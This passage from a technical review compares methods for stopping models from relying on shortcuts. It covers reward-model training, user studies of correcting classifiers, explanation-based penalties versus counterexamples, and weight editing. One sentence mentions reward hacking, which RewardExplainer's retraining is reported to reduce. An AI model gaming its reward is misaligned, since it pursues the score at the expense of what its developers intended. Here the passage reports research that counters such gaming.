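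RewardBench tests whether a model gives the better of two answers a higher score. reWordBench repeats the test after changes that shouldn't matter, such as added quotation marks or typing errors. The table gives accuracy for reward models built on Gemma-2-9B. RRM is an earlier method that makes new pairs by combining existing answers with other questions.

| Test | Original pairs only | RRM | Crome |
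|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, average | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |
| RewardBench, ordinary chat | 97.9% | 97.1% | 97.5% |
| RewardBench, difficult chat | 63.6% | 71.1% | 72.3% |
| RewardBench, safety | 77.5% | 74.7% | 87.1% |
| RewardBench, reasoning | 85.9% | 87.3% | 94.4% |
| reWordBench | 60.0% | 64.7% | 72.7% |
| Held-out pairs like the training data | 74.6% | 75.2% | 74.0% |

Crome's gains were largest on safety, reasoning and the altered answers. It did slightly worse on pairs like the training data, which would be expected if it had stopped relying on a shortcut. In a second type of reward model, which scores each answer separately, Crome trailed RRM on difficult chat, with 65.8% against 69.2%.

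Some of the improvement may be knowledge passed on from Gemini. When the smaller Gemma-3-27B made the pairs, accuracy was 85.2% on RewardBench and 67.9% on reWordBench. Srivastava and colleagues take the remaining gain as a sign that the method matters more than the language model behind it. But RRM only rearranges existing answers, so comparing Crome with RRM doesn't separate the effect of Crome's design from the effect of newly written examples.

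Crome doesn't use human corrections. The original preferences, from UltraFeedback, also came from GPT-4, although the paper calls them human. For the global-warming question, Gemini listed format among the qualities that matter. This is reasonable when someone has asked for a table, but it means that Gemini's output determines when format is treated as a shortcut. Gemini's edits also sometimes change more than intended. The version that was meant only to be less concise also included a false claim that reflected sunlight causes warming, and the automated check passed it.

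### Rules from designers and explanations from software

*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, June 2026) again lets the designers decide which features are irrelevant. They write rules for removing surface features such as formatting and wordiness. During training, a program applies the rules to the preferred answer and measures how much its lead over the rejected one changes. If the lead falls from 2 to 1.5, the pair's weight in training falls from 1 to 0.5. The program uses the altered answers only for this measurement, never as training examples.

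On the benchmark RM-Bench, this raised the overall accuracy of a reward model built on Qwen3-4B from 69.0% to 73.1%. On the hardest pairs, where style tends to favour the worse answer, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 50.0%, which is no better than guessing. The measurement has to be updated as the model learns, because weights calculated once before training lowered overall accuracy to 66.4%.

Another approach separates relevant from irrelevant information inside the reward model. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026), this made the average score almost constant across answers of different lengths. The reward model was therefore less sensitive to length, though not necessarily better at judging quality.

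*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu et al., 2026) comes closer to the original loop of explanation and correction. It trains a language model to describe the behaviours that a particular reward model favours. To test a description, a program adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The description passes if the first score rises and the second falls. In one experiment, 48% of the trained model's descriptions passed, compared with 36% of those written by GPT-4o.

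He and colleagues then select behaviours that seem unrelated to an answer's quality. They add these to rejected answers, check that the preferred answers are still better, and retrain the reward model on the new pairs. This reduced reward hacking on their benchmarks. But because they add these behaviours only to rejected answers, a reward model that previously rewarded compliments, for example, might learn to penalise them instead of ignoring them. Adding the behaviour to both answers in some pairs would reduce that risk.

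## How people give corrections: effort, errors and trust

In most of the experiments described so far, a program supplied the corrections, so they took no human time and rarely contained mistakes. People need time to give corrections and sometimes object to the wrong features. They also form an opinion of the model while they work, which affects whether they rely on it later. Few experiments have measured any of this, and the main ones used small text classifiers or tiny images.

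### Changing the words that a message sorter uses

*Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) describes EluciDebug, a program that lets people edit a classifier's reasons directly. It looks like an email program and sorts messages into two folders. It shows which words led to each prediction, and the user can add words, remove them, or drag a bar to make a word count for more or less.

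The classifier uses naive Bayes, a simple method that estimates how often each word occurs in each folder. For word $n$ and folder $c$, the estimate is

$$P(n \mid c) = \frac{p_{nc} + F_{nc}}{\sum_x p_{xc} + \sum_x F_{xc}}$$

$F$ counts the word's real occurrences in the folder's training messages, and $p$ is a number of imaginary occurrences. Normally $p$ is 1 for each word, so that no estimate is zero. Dragging the bar up increases $p$. Suppose the classifier uses ten words, which occur 90 times in total in the hockey messages, and four of those occurrences are "goalie". The estimate for "goalie" is 5/100, or 5%. If the user raises its $p$ from 1 to 11, the estimate becomes 15/110, or about 14%.

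This resembles the data route, except that the program adds imaginary words instead of whole copies of messages. It also increases $p$ as the user labels more messages, so the correction keeps its influence, which avoids the problem Slany later called catastrophic feedback forgetting.

Kulesza and colleagues recruited 77 people with little or no programming experience. Each had 30 minutes to make the program sort newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball as accurately as possible. They started with five labelled posts on each sport and 1,185 unlabelled ones. Forty people used the full program, and 37 used a version without explanations, in which they could only label posts.

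| Average per person | Labels only | Labels and word corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Posts labelled | 182 | 47 |
| Words added, removed or adjusted | – | 61 |
| F1 of the classifier people worked with | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| F1 when retrained on their labels, using every word | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Each action in the correction group raised F1 by about twice as much as each label in the other group (0.34 points compared with 0.16). But each action also took longer, about 17 seconds compared with 10 (the half hour divided by the number of actions), so the advantage per minute was much smaller.

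The last row of the table is a bigger problem for word corrections. During the experiment, the labels-only classifier could use only the ten words that the program selected as most informative. When Kulesza and colleagues retrained it on every word in the labelled posts, the labels-only group was well ahead of the correction group. Even the correction group's 47 labels, used without the corrections, gave an F1 of 0.87, slightly better than the 0.85 the group had reached with corrections. For this task, half an hour was better spent labelling posts for an ordinary classifier. Corrections look more useful when there are few examples to label, such as when someone creates a new email folder.

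The explanations seemed to help people understand the classifier. On a test of how it made its predictions, the correction group scored 15.8 out of 24 and the other group scored 10.4. Most of the difference came from words with no obvious connection to the topic. However, the correction group could see a chart of the classifier's important words during the test, so their score partly measures whether they could read the chart. Most people in both groups missed that the number of messages in each folder also affected the predictions. The correction group did not report a noticeably heavier workload, although they had more to look at.

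### Judging one word at a time

People who correct one feature at a time can easily overlook the effect on the whole model. In *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, Wu, Weld and Heer (2019) tested how much this matters when people choose the words that a film review classifier uses.

They first asked 100 crowd workers whether each of 56 words would help a machine tell positive reviews from negative ones. The screen showed the word in ten short extracts, along with two scores that supposedly measured the model's performance with and without it. The scores were invented, and some contradicted common sense. For "amazing", the model appeared to do far better without the word. The workers' decisions depended about three times as strongly on how positive or negative a word was as on the scores. The task took just under 14 minutes on average, or about 15 seconds per word, and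 people slowed down when the word and the scores conflicted.

The second experiment used real models and 25 people with some training in machine learning. Each person worked with a random forest trained on 400 reviews. The model used about 6,460 words and short phrases as features, and each person judged the 56 most informative features. After each rejection, the program deleted the feature and retrained the model. It showed scores measured on 100 other reviews.

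On 2,500 separate test reviews, the edited models were no better on average than the originals. Some people ended up with a better model, but its performance had gone up and down along the way, so the final gain may have been luck.

The scores on the screen were probably mostly noise. Including or excluding a single word changed them by four or five points on average, or a handful of reviews out of 100. One feature among 6,460 is unlikely to matter that much. People removed 28 words on average, and the scores supported removing 14 of them. Random choices would have agreed with the scores about 13 times, so people seem to have relied mainly on their own judgement.

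Following the scores more closely might not have helped either. Someone who keeps a word because it has a higher score adds no knowledge of their own, and may only reinforce a chance pattern in the data. Wu and colleagues also simulated several ways of choosing words, with different datasets and learning algorithms, and found no significant improvement on test data. Choosing words helped in a few extreme settings, where it slightly improved a bad model.

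This is good evidence against pruning an ordinary classifier by hand, but weaker evidence about removing a shortcut. The test reviews came from the same collection as the training reviews, so a word that was misleading everywhere else would still have helped on the test, as in Ribeiro and colleagues' newsgroup posts. People in the second experiment were also limited to deleting less than 1% of the features.

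The amount of training data matters too. Wu and colleagues describe earlier research in which choosing words did help when there were at most 50 labelled documents. In another study they cite, ideal marks helped more than marks from real users, and some algorithms did worse with the users' marks than with none. Simulated corrections are therefore likely to overstate what ordinary users can achieve.

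### How explanations and feedback affect trust

An explanation can change what people think of a model even if they never correct it. Teso and Kersting tested this with 17 students from an introductory deep learning course. The students watched a program learn to classify black-and-white images of three by three pixels. They knew the correct rule, that an image is positive if both top corners are white.

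The students saw three sessions with the same five images and the same predictions. The first three predictions were wrong and the last two were right. The first session had no explanations. In the other two, the program highlighted the two pixels that supposedly mattered most. It highlighted the correct pixels only for the last two images in the second session, and never in the third. The table shows the share of students who answered "yes".

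| Question | No explanations | Explanations become correct | Explanations stay wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did it learn to classify images correctly? | 65% | 76% | 29% |
| Did it learn the correct rule? | 35% | 65% | 12% |
| Would you like to check ten more images? | 82% | 71% | 41% |

Wrong explanations made students doubt the predictions as well as the rule, even though the predictions were the same in every session. But the rise from 35% to 65% is a change from only six students to eleven. Every student also saw all three sessions, so they could probably guess what the questionnaire was about.

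Schramowski and colleagues ran a larger version online with 106 people, each of whom saw only one kind of session. Each session had 30 images, and the program's accuracy rose from 50% on the first ten to 100% on the last ten. One group saw no explanations, a second saw explanations that were correct from the sixth image onwards, and a third saw explanations that consistently showed a wrong rule from the twelfth onwards.

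At the end, people who had seen wrong explanations trusted the program significantly less than either of the other groups. Their belief that it had learned the right rule did not rise significantly, even when its predictions became perfect. Final trust did not differ significantly between people who had seen correct explanations and people who had seen none. The larger study therefore supports the earlier finding that wrong explanations lower trust, but does not clearly support the finding that correct ones raise it.

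People were right to lose trust, because the program had learned the wrong rule. This was easy to judge, since they knew the correct rule and had only nine pixels to look at. Explanations for the sugar beet leaves would be much harder to judge. Explanations can also be poor early in training just because the model has seen little data. Teso and Kersting suggest hiding them for the first few rounds to avoid confusing the person giving feedback.

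Neither questionnaire let people correct anything. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) did ask participants for feedback on a simulated system that detected objects in images. Giving feedback lowered people's trust in the system and their estimate of its accuracy, whether or not the system improved in response, possibly because people who have to look for mistakes remember more of them. People who correct a model may therefore underrate it afterwards.

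### Examples that make a model look better than it is

A person can also misjudge a model because of which examples they see. In CAIPI and similar methods, these are usually the ones the model is least certain about. Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso (2020), in *Toward Machine-Guided, Human-Initiated Explanatory Interactive Learning*, describe how this selection can hide a model's worst mistakes, a problem they call narrative bias.

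They demonstrate it with red and blue points in a plane. The 100 red points form 25 small clusters on a grid, and 941 blue points fill the space between them. The classifier starts with about ten labelled points, which cover only a few of the red clusters, and it confidently labels the other clusters blue. The points it is uncertain about all lie around the red clusters it has already found, so the program selects those points. The classifier soon becomes accurate there. The person sees correct predictions with sensible explanations, and never sees the clusters that the classifier has missed.

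*Machine Guides, Human Supervises* (2020), a longer paper by the same researchers, measures the bias as the classifier's score on the examples shown minus its score on a test set. On the red and blue points, selecting uncertain examples gave an average F1 of 0.52 on the test set and a bias of 0.34, so the classifier looked much better than it was.

On 12 of 15 standard tables of real data, the bias went the other way, and the uncertain examples made the classifier look worse than it was. This makes sense because uncertain examples tend to be the hardest. Popordanoska and colleagues then reversed the labels in some clusters of each table and gave those examples 25 times the usual weight. After this change, the uncertain examples made the classifier look better than it was on all 15 tables. Only the direction of the reported biases is informative, because some are larger than 1, which is impossible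 for a difference between two F1 scores. Narrative bias therefore seems to be a problem mainly when a model is confidently wrong about whole groups of examples.

Selecting uncertain examples can hide a shortcut in the same way, as it would have with the hospital tags in Koebler and colleagues' knee X-rays.

Popordanoska and colleagues propose letting the person use a summary of the whole model to choose the examples. Their software fits a small decision tree to the classifier's predictions and presents it as a list of rules, usually five to 30. One rule for hepatitis patients predicts death for anyone aged 39 to 48 whose level of alkaline phosphatase, a liver enzyme, is above 73. A doctor who thinks this is wrong can supply an example of a patient who breaks the rule, and the program adds it to the training data.

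This raised the average F1 on the red and blue points from 0.52 to 0.70. On the unaltered real tables, the method did better than selecting uncertain examples in some cases and worse in others. It also had the lowest bias on every table, but this followed from the test's design, because the simulated supervisor was designed to pick examples that the classifier got wrong, so the score on those examples was bound to be low.

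The experiments used a simulated supervisor instead of real people. It knew all the correct labels and found the worst rule about 90% of the time, though less attentive versions did nearly as well. Checking 30 rules takes more effort than checking one explanation, and the rules only approximate the classifier. Popordanoska and colleagues suggest using the rule summary occasionally, for example when new labels stop changing the model, and letting the program choose examples the rest of the time. This seems sensible, because a person who sees only the selected examples can't notice what is missing from them.

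### Corrections that don't fit in a mask

Sometimes a person knows what is wrong but can't express it by marking pixels. Suppose a classifier relies on a cube's colour when it should use its shape. Both properties belong to the same pixels, so marking the cube as irrelevant also removes the shape, and marking it as relevant leaves the colour in place. The correction "ignore colour, use shape" requires features other than pixels.

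In 2021, Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting, in *Right for the Right Concept*, built a dataset to test such corrections. CLEVR-Hans, named partly after the horse, contains computer-generated scenes of simple solid objects. The smaller version has three classes:

- Scenes in the first class contain a large cube and a large cylinder. The cube is always grey in the training and validation images, but has a random colour in the test images.
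- Scenes in the second class contain a small sphere and a small metal cube. The sphere is always metal in the training and validation images, but can also be rubber in the test images.
- Scenes in the third class contain a large blue sphere and a small yellow one, with no confounder.

The larger version has seven classes, four of them with a confounder.

The model's first network turns the image into a table with one row per object and columns for properties such as size, shape, material and colour. A second network classifies the scene from this table. The attribution gives each cell a score, so a person can see that the model relied on "grey" and mark that cell without marking "cube". The training penalty is the same kind as before, but it applies to named properties instead of pixels.

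Stammer and colleagues compared this two-stage model with an ordinary convolutional network. They corrected the convolutional network with exact outlines of the relevant objects, and the two-stage model with the true rules for each class. The table gives accuracy on the test images, where the confounders are no longer correlated with the labels.

| Model | Three classes | Seven classes |
|---|---|---|
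| Convolutional, labels only | 70.3% | 84.5% |
| Convolutional, objects outlined | 70.8% | 89.3% |
| Two-stage, labels only | 81.7% | 91.0% |
| Two-stage, properties corrected | 91.3% | 95.0% |

All the models scored at least 96% on validation images that still had the confounders. With three classes, outlining the objects barely helped the convolutional network, even though its heat maps now showed the right objects. Correcting properties raised the two-stage model's accuracy by almost ten points. Outlines helped more with seven classes, adding about five points.

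The gain from correcting properties is convincing, but the simulated user was unusually well informed, because it knew the complete rule for every class. Anyone who knows these rules could write them as a short program and apply it to the table, without training the second network.

A second test used feedback closer to what a real person might say. Stammer and colleagues gave the model one instruction for all images, never to use the colour grey, so nobody had to mark individual images. Accuracy on the first class rose from 53.0% to 83.6%.

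However, average accuracy over the three classes rose only from 81.7% to 83.3%. Since the classes are the same size, accuracy on the other two must have fallen from about 96% to about 83%. Stammer and colleagues describe the overall effect as a minor advantage and don't discuss this loss. Results varied considerably between runs, but the figures suggest that a correct, simple instruction can still reduce a model's accuracy on other classes.

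The approach also depends on the first network, which had already learned to recognise these objects' properties from labelled scenes. A person can object to "grey" only because the table has an entry for it. Photographs of skin or leaves don't come with such a list, and a confounder that nobody thought to include would not appear in the explanation.

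## The two routes compared: accuracy, marks needed, computation and side effects

Few of the experiments described so far compared the loss route and the data route under equal conditions. Friedrich and colleagues compared six methods using the same networks, images and masks. Five change the loss, and the sixth adds counterexamples, as CAIPI does. The gradient penalty did less well in two comparisons from 2026 that used harder confounders and ordinary photographs.

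### Six methods on the same images

The six-method comparison used the decoy digits, the decoy clothing images and the ISIC skin lesions. Each digit and clothing image had a perfect mask, and the counterexample method added one copy of each image with the marked pixels randomised. The table gives test accuracy averaged over five runs. "Grad-CAM reward" is a simplified version of HINT that trains the heat map to match the object.

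| Training | Decoy digits | Decoy clothing | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 78.9% | 58.3% | 88.4% |
| Gradient penalty | 98.8% | 89.4% | 88.1% |
| Grad-CAM penalty | 97.4% | 78.6% | 88.4% |
| Influence penalty | 99.1% | 87.6% | 80.3% |
| CDEP | 97.1% | 76.7% | 87.9% |
| Grad-CAM reward | 96.6% | 58.2% | 87.7% |
| Counterexamples | 98.9% | 87.7% | 87.5% |
| Labels only, no decoys in training | 98.8% | 89.1% | – |

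On the decoy clothing images, the gradient penalty and counterexamples both came close to the accuracy of a network trained without decoys. The penalty's 1.7-point lead is not a good reason to prefer it, because Friedrich and colleagues tried penalty weights from 0.01 to a million and kept those with the best test accuracy. A developer without unconfounded images couldn't do this. Counterexamples have no penalty weight to tune. In Teso and Kersting's test on decoy clothing, which method was more accurate depended on the number of counterexample copies.

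The Grad-CAM reward's failure on the clothing images is odd, because the same method gained 21 points with masks that covered only part of the relevant region. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that rewarding the right region isn't enough to overcome the decoy, but unstable training seems at least as likely an explanation.

No method raised accuracy on the skin lesions. The researchers had removed images with coloured patches from the test set, so the shortcut could neither help nor mislead a network, and the test could not have shown much. On a second set that included patched benign images, the uncorrected network scored 4.6 points higher than on the first, the network trained with the gradient penalty scored 6.1 points higher, and the one trained with counterexamples scored 5.1 points higher. The researchers conclude that the networks still used the patches to some extent, though patched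 images may simply be easier to classify.

### Few marks and incomplete marks

When Friedrich and colleagues reduced the number of marked images, the gradient penalty still overcame the decoys with a few dozen, while counterexamples needed considerably more.

This is probably because a copy counts as only one training example. If someone corrects 50 of 60,000 images and the program makes one copy of each, the copies make up less than 0.1% of the training set. A network can get all of them wrong and barely increase its total loss. By contrast, developers can multiply the penalty by any number, and for the clothing images that number was 100. Making more copies per correction or giving each copy more weight could narrow this gap, but Slany's analysis showed that too many copies can do harm.

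The difference was larger when the masks covered only half of each decoy. The table shows how many points each method gained over the uncorrected network.

| Method | Digits, full mask | Digits, half mask | Clothing, full mask | Clothing, half mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | 19.9 | 19.6 | 31.1 | 24.2 |
| Counterexamples | 20.0 | 6.7 | 29.4 | 3.4 |

Half of the decoy remains in every copy, and its shade still matches the label, so a network can use the shortcut to classify both the originals and the copies.

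It is less obvious why the penalty works so well when only half of the decoy is marked. In a linear model with one weight per pixel, training could avoid the penalty by moving weight from the marked half to the unmarked half. A convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere in the image, so making it insensitive to one half of a plain grey square probably makes it less sensitive to the other half too. If so, the penalty would have a smaller advantage for a confounder whose parts look different from each other.

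The earlier advice to mark too little when in doubt therefore applies only to gradient-based penalties. With counterexamples, it is safer to mark too much, as long as the object stays intact.

Friedrich and colleagues used arbitrary masks to cast doubt on CDEP, but these masks made little difference to the gradient penalty or counterexamples. On the clothing images, accuracy rose by 1.4 points with the gradient penalty and fell by 1.2 points with counterexamples, both well within the variation between runs. With the influence penalty, it fell by 37.3 points. The researchers also report that CDEP gained 6.0 points with completely empty masks, but this was smaller than the standard deviation of 8.7.

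In practice, people usually discover a shortcut after training. The researchers therefore trained networks on labels alone for 50 passes through the data before turning on each correction. The gradient penalty and counterexamples worked under these conditions, but CDEP and the influence penalty did not. With the gradient penalty, accuracy dropped sharply before recovering, so a developer who stopped early could wrongly conclude that the correction had failed.

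### A clean heat map can be misleading

Penalising one kind of explanation can improve that explanation much more than others. Friedrich and colleagues measured this by calculating the share of marked pixels whose positive attribution exceeds the average attribution in the test set. If four of a decoy's 16 pixels exceed that threshold, the score is 25%. Lower scores are better. The next table shows the scores for the clothing images.

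| Training | Input gradient | Grad-CAM | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 25.0% | 34.8% | 57.6% |
| Gradient penalty | 0.0% | 24.2% | 27.4% |
| Grad-CAM penalty | 2.1% | 4.6% | 38.1% |
| Counterexamples | 8.1% | 24.4% | 31.1% |

In the gradient-penalised network, input gradients would show no trace of the decoy, but Grad-CAM and LIME would still highlight about a quarter of it. Developers should therefore check a corrected model with at least one explanation method that they did not use in training.

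The remaining highlights don't prove that the network still used the decoy. Its accuracy matched that of a network trained without decoys, and both Grad-CAM and LIME are coarse enough to highlight pixels near a relevant region. The comparison doesn't include scores for such a network, which would show how much highlighting to expect.

On the skin lesions, the Grad-CAM penalty reduced the Grad-CAM score from 35.2% to 0.9% and left accuracy unchanged. The LIME score also fell, from 63.6% to 34.7%, which is better evidence of a real change because training did not use LIME. Counterexamples changed the three scores by at most about two points.

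In *One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL*, Friedrich, Steinmann and Kersting (2023) tried penalising several explanations at once. Adding the Grad-CAM penalty to the gradient penalty reduced the Grad-CAM score on the clothing from 24.2% to 2.7%. The LIME score stayed about the same, and accuracy fell from 89.4% to 86.9%.

They also combined the two routes. Adding counterexamples to the gradient penalty gave 89.3% accuracy, no better than the penalty alone. Counterexamples helped weaker methods, raising the Grad-CAM penalty from 78.6% to 86.4% and the Grad-CAM reward from 58.2% to 87.3%, but neither combination beat counterexamples alone, which scored 87.7%. This dataset isn't a good test of combinations, because the best single methods had already reached the accuracy possible without decoys.

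Explanations can still reveal something new after a correction, as they did with the dark corners of the lesion photographs. A network trained with the Grad-CAM reward highlighted the lesion more reliably than the network corrected by a penalty. Ghitu and colleagues cite 2023 research by Li and colleagues in which reducing a model's reliance on one shortcut increased its reliance on others. They regard this mainly as a problem of finding all the confounders, which is fair, but neither route can correct for a confounder that nobody has noticed.

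### Squares, backgrounds and colour tints

A small square in the corner is an easy confounder to mark and remove. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested whether results for squares hold for other confounders. They placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added one of three confounders: a coloured square, a type of background that went with the label, or a tint over the whole image. The confounder matched the label in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images.

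VisFIS tested its four objectives separately. One, training on copies that show only the clothing, is a version of the data route. Two act on gradients and belong to the loss route. The fourth, which makes the network less certain when the clothing is missing, rarely helped.

On test images with random confounders, training on the cut-out copies raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average. The two attribution losses raised it by at most 1.6 points, although they increased the share of attribution on the clothing by up to 14 points. The increase in attribution was larger in gradient-based explanations than in LIME, SHAP and occlusion, so the problem of fitting one kind of explanation appeared here too.

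The cut-outs helped most with squares and with backgrounds that correlated strongly with the label. They helped less with tints, because the clothing in each copy was still tinted. A mask can't separate a property from the object that has it, which was also the problem with the coloured cubes in CLEVR-Hans.

Dembinsky and colleagues also tested the networks on images showing only the clothing or only the confounder. Training on the cut-outs produced the clearest shift towards relying on the clothing. But this test favours that method, which trains on the same kind of image, so the results on complete images are better evidence. All the gains are somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose each objective's strength using test images with random confounders.

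These results favour the data route more than the six-method comparison did. The masks in that comparison marked only a small decoy, while the losses here had to control everything outside the clothing. Replacing a whole background is also a large change, and a small gradient at the training examples does not guarantee that such a change will have little effect.

### Accuracy and focus on photographs of people

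*Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification* (Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues, 2026) compared CAIPI, the gradient penalty and a hybrid on classifying gender in everyday photographs. Classifiers for this task often rely on stereotyped cues, such as the objects around a person. The study used 1,830 COCO images that each showed one person, and the first author labelled half of them male and half female.

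The experiment used COCO's outlines of the people instead of human feedback, marking everything outside them as irrelevant. In each round, the program selected five photographs, either ones the model was uncertain about or ones it had classified correctly with more than 90% confidence. For CAIPI, the program made one, three or five copies of each photograph and altered the surroundings, for example by inverting the colours. The hybrid method used both the copies and the penalty.

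The table shows each method's most accurate setting, and the CAIPI and hybrid settings whose explanations best matched the person's outline. Overlap is twice the area shared by the explanation and the outline, divided by the sum of their areas, so 1 is a perfect match.

| Training | Photographs selected | Copies | Accuracy | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | – | – | 74.6% | 0.32 |
| CAIPI, most accurate | Uncertain | 1 | 75.4% | 0.34 |
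| CAIPI, best overlap | Confident | 5 | 66.1% | 0.50 |
| Gradient penalty, most accurate | Confident | – | 72.4% | 0.36 |
| Hybrid, most accurate | Confident | 1 | 74.9% | 0.46 |
| Hybrid, best overlap | Confident | 1 | 73.3% | 0.49 |

The hybrid seems to be the best compromise, since it improved overlap considerably with little or no loss of accuracy. The penalty alone reached between 68.4% and 72.4% accuracy and changed overlap only slightly. However, the overlap scores are not all comparable, because the most accurate hybrid and penalty settings used an explanation that the network learns during training, while the CAIPI scores came from Grad-CAM.

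CAIPI probably classified only one more test photograph correctly than the uncorrected model. The paper gives a test set of 257 images, but the two accuracies match 88 and 89 correct answers out of 118, and the stated training, validation and test sets add up to 118 fewer images than the full dataset. Even with 257 test images, the lead would be only about two photographs. With 118, each accuracy has a standard error of about four points, so most of the differences in the table could be due to chance.

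The largest drop, from 74.6% to 66.1%, came with the best overlap. A model that stops using the surroundings should lose some accuracy if they are also informative in the test photographs, as the sugar beet study showed. Satriani and colleagues did not test on altered backgrounds, so it is unclear how much of the loss has this harmless explanation.

The CAIPI setting with the best overlap made more mistakes than the uncorrected model. Misclassified women rose from about 14% of all test images to 18%, and misclassified men from 12% to 16%. The reported gain in fairness is a fall in women's share of the mistakes from 53.8% to 52.0%, which is hard to call an improvement when both groups were misclassified more often. The outlines also included people's clothes, so the corrections did nothing to discourage stereotypes based on clothing.

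Selecting photographs with confident predictions gave better overlap than selecting those with uncertain predictions in every setting. This supports Koebler and colleagues' choice for knee X-rays. For CAIPI, though, selecting confident predictions also gave lower accuracy each time.

### The routes criterion by criterion

The data route needs only a model that can be retrained, so it also suits a developer who can submit training examples to someone else's system but cannot change the loss.

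The gradient penalty made training take about five times as long in the tests by Friedrich and colleagues. On the clothing images, it raised the training time from 95 to 489 seconds, while the Grad-CAM penalty raised it to 284 and one counterexample per image raised it to 179. If each further set of counterexamples adds the same 84 seconds, training with five per image would take about 515 seconds, slightly longer than with the gradient penalty. Counterexamples for a few dozen corrected images would add almost no time.

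A strong gradient penalty can also weaken a network's response to useful features. Ghitu and colleagues found that, on skin lesions, the penalty raised worst-group accuracy but lowered the average across groups from 82.0% to 72.5%. They also calculated how much the gradients could vary when the marked pixels changed. This fell more than 200-fold for both the marked and unmarked regions, which suggests that the network had become less sensitive to the lesion as well as the patch. *Do regularization methods for shortcut mitigation work as intended?* (2025) reports a similar problem with general penalties such as L1 and L2, which often suppress causal features along with spurious ones.

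The table compares the basic form of each route, a gradient penalty and a set of randomised copies.

| Criterion | Loss route | Data route |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Developers must be able to change the loss and compute gradients. | Developers only need to retrain the model on added examples. |
| Differentiability | The model and the explanation must both be differentiable. | Any trainable model works, including a random forest. |
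| Computation | Second derivatives made training about five times as long. | More data makes training longer; one copy per image roughly doubled the time. |
| Replacement values | None, because the example does not change. | Someone must choose plausible values that don't become a new confounder. |
| Tuning | The right penalty weight varies widely between datasets, and too large a weight ruins the model. | There is no penalty weight, but the number and type of copies matter. |
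| Marked examples needed | A few dozen were enough for the decoys. | Considerably more, because each copy has little influence. |
| Incomplete marks | Most of the benefit remained with half of each decoy marked. | Most of the benefit disappeared, because the copies still contained the confounder. |
| Harm to useful features | A strong penalty can reduce sensitivity to the whole image. | An alteration that reaches the object can make the label wrong. |

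A gradient penalty is a sensible first choice when the confounder is small and has a clear location, the network is differentiable, and few people are available to mark images. Training on altered copies is more attractive when software can reliably cut out the relevant object, since this solves both incomplete marks and too few copies.

### Editing the weights directly

Both routes require further training. In *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) instead edit the weights of a trained image classifier, using as little as one image and a cleaned copy of it. For a photograph of a skin lesion, they made the cleaned copy by covering the coloured patch with skin from elsewhere in the image.

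The method treats a layer as a table $W$ that turns input features $k$ into output features $v = Wk$. The edit should make the layer respond to the patched image's features, $k^*$, as it responds to the cleaned copy:

$$W' = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k^*)^\top$$

$\Lambda$ is a list of numbers that the program adjusts until the output is right. $C$ summarises the features of the layer's other inputs, and its inverse directs the change away from features that the layer often uses.

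Suppose a layer has one output and two input features, lesion texture and patch colour, with weights (1, 2). The cleaned image has features (1, 0) and an output of 1. The patched image has features (1, 1) and an output of 3, which the edit should lower to 1. If ten of the layer's other inputs have features (1, 0) and one has features (0, 1), $C$ has 10 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the change in weights must be a multiple of (0.1, 1). Adding −1.82 times this vector gives new weights of about (0.82, 0.18), which lower the patched image's output to 1 and the cleaned image's output only to 0.82. Without $C$, the new weights would be (0, 1), and the cleaned image's output would drop to 0.

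Attributions determine which layer to edit, but nobody corrects them, unlike in the loss route. The program gradually changes the patched image into the cleaned one and calculates how much each layer's features contribute to the change in the prediction. It then edits the layer where an edit should reduce that change most and checks overall accuracy. It repeats this until the change is small enough or accuracy has fallen too far.

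With ten cleaned skin images, the edits almost removed the effect of the patch. The original network recognised 87.5% of benign lesions with a patch and 61.5% of those without one, a gap of 26 points. After the edits, it recognised 62.5% and 61.0%. The gap narrowed because the network recognised fewer patched lesions, not because it got better at judging lesions. Overall accuracy rose from 79.0% to 80.0%.

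Yang and colleagues' comparison with retraining is limited because they fine-tuned only the last convolutional layer, on at most 20 cleaned images, and did not test a gradient penalty or a large set of counterexamples. Their edits raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 62.9% to 69.2%. They report 63.6% for worst-group training, but Sagawa and colleagues had reached 86.0% with it, so the edits are not clearly better than existing methods when group labels are available.

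Direct editing combines requirements of both routes. Developers need access to the weights, and someone has to make a realistic cleaned copy of each image. The theoretical argument for the method assumes that the network saw inputs both with and without the confounder during training, so it doesn't cover a confounder that appears in every training image, such as the squares in the decoy digits.
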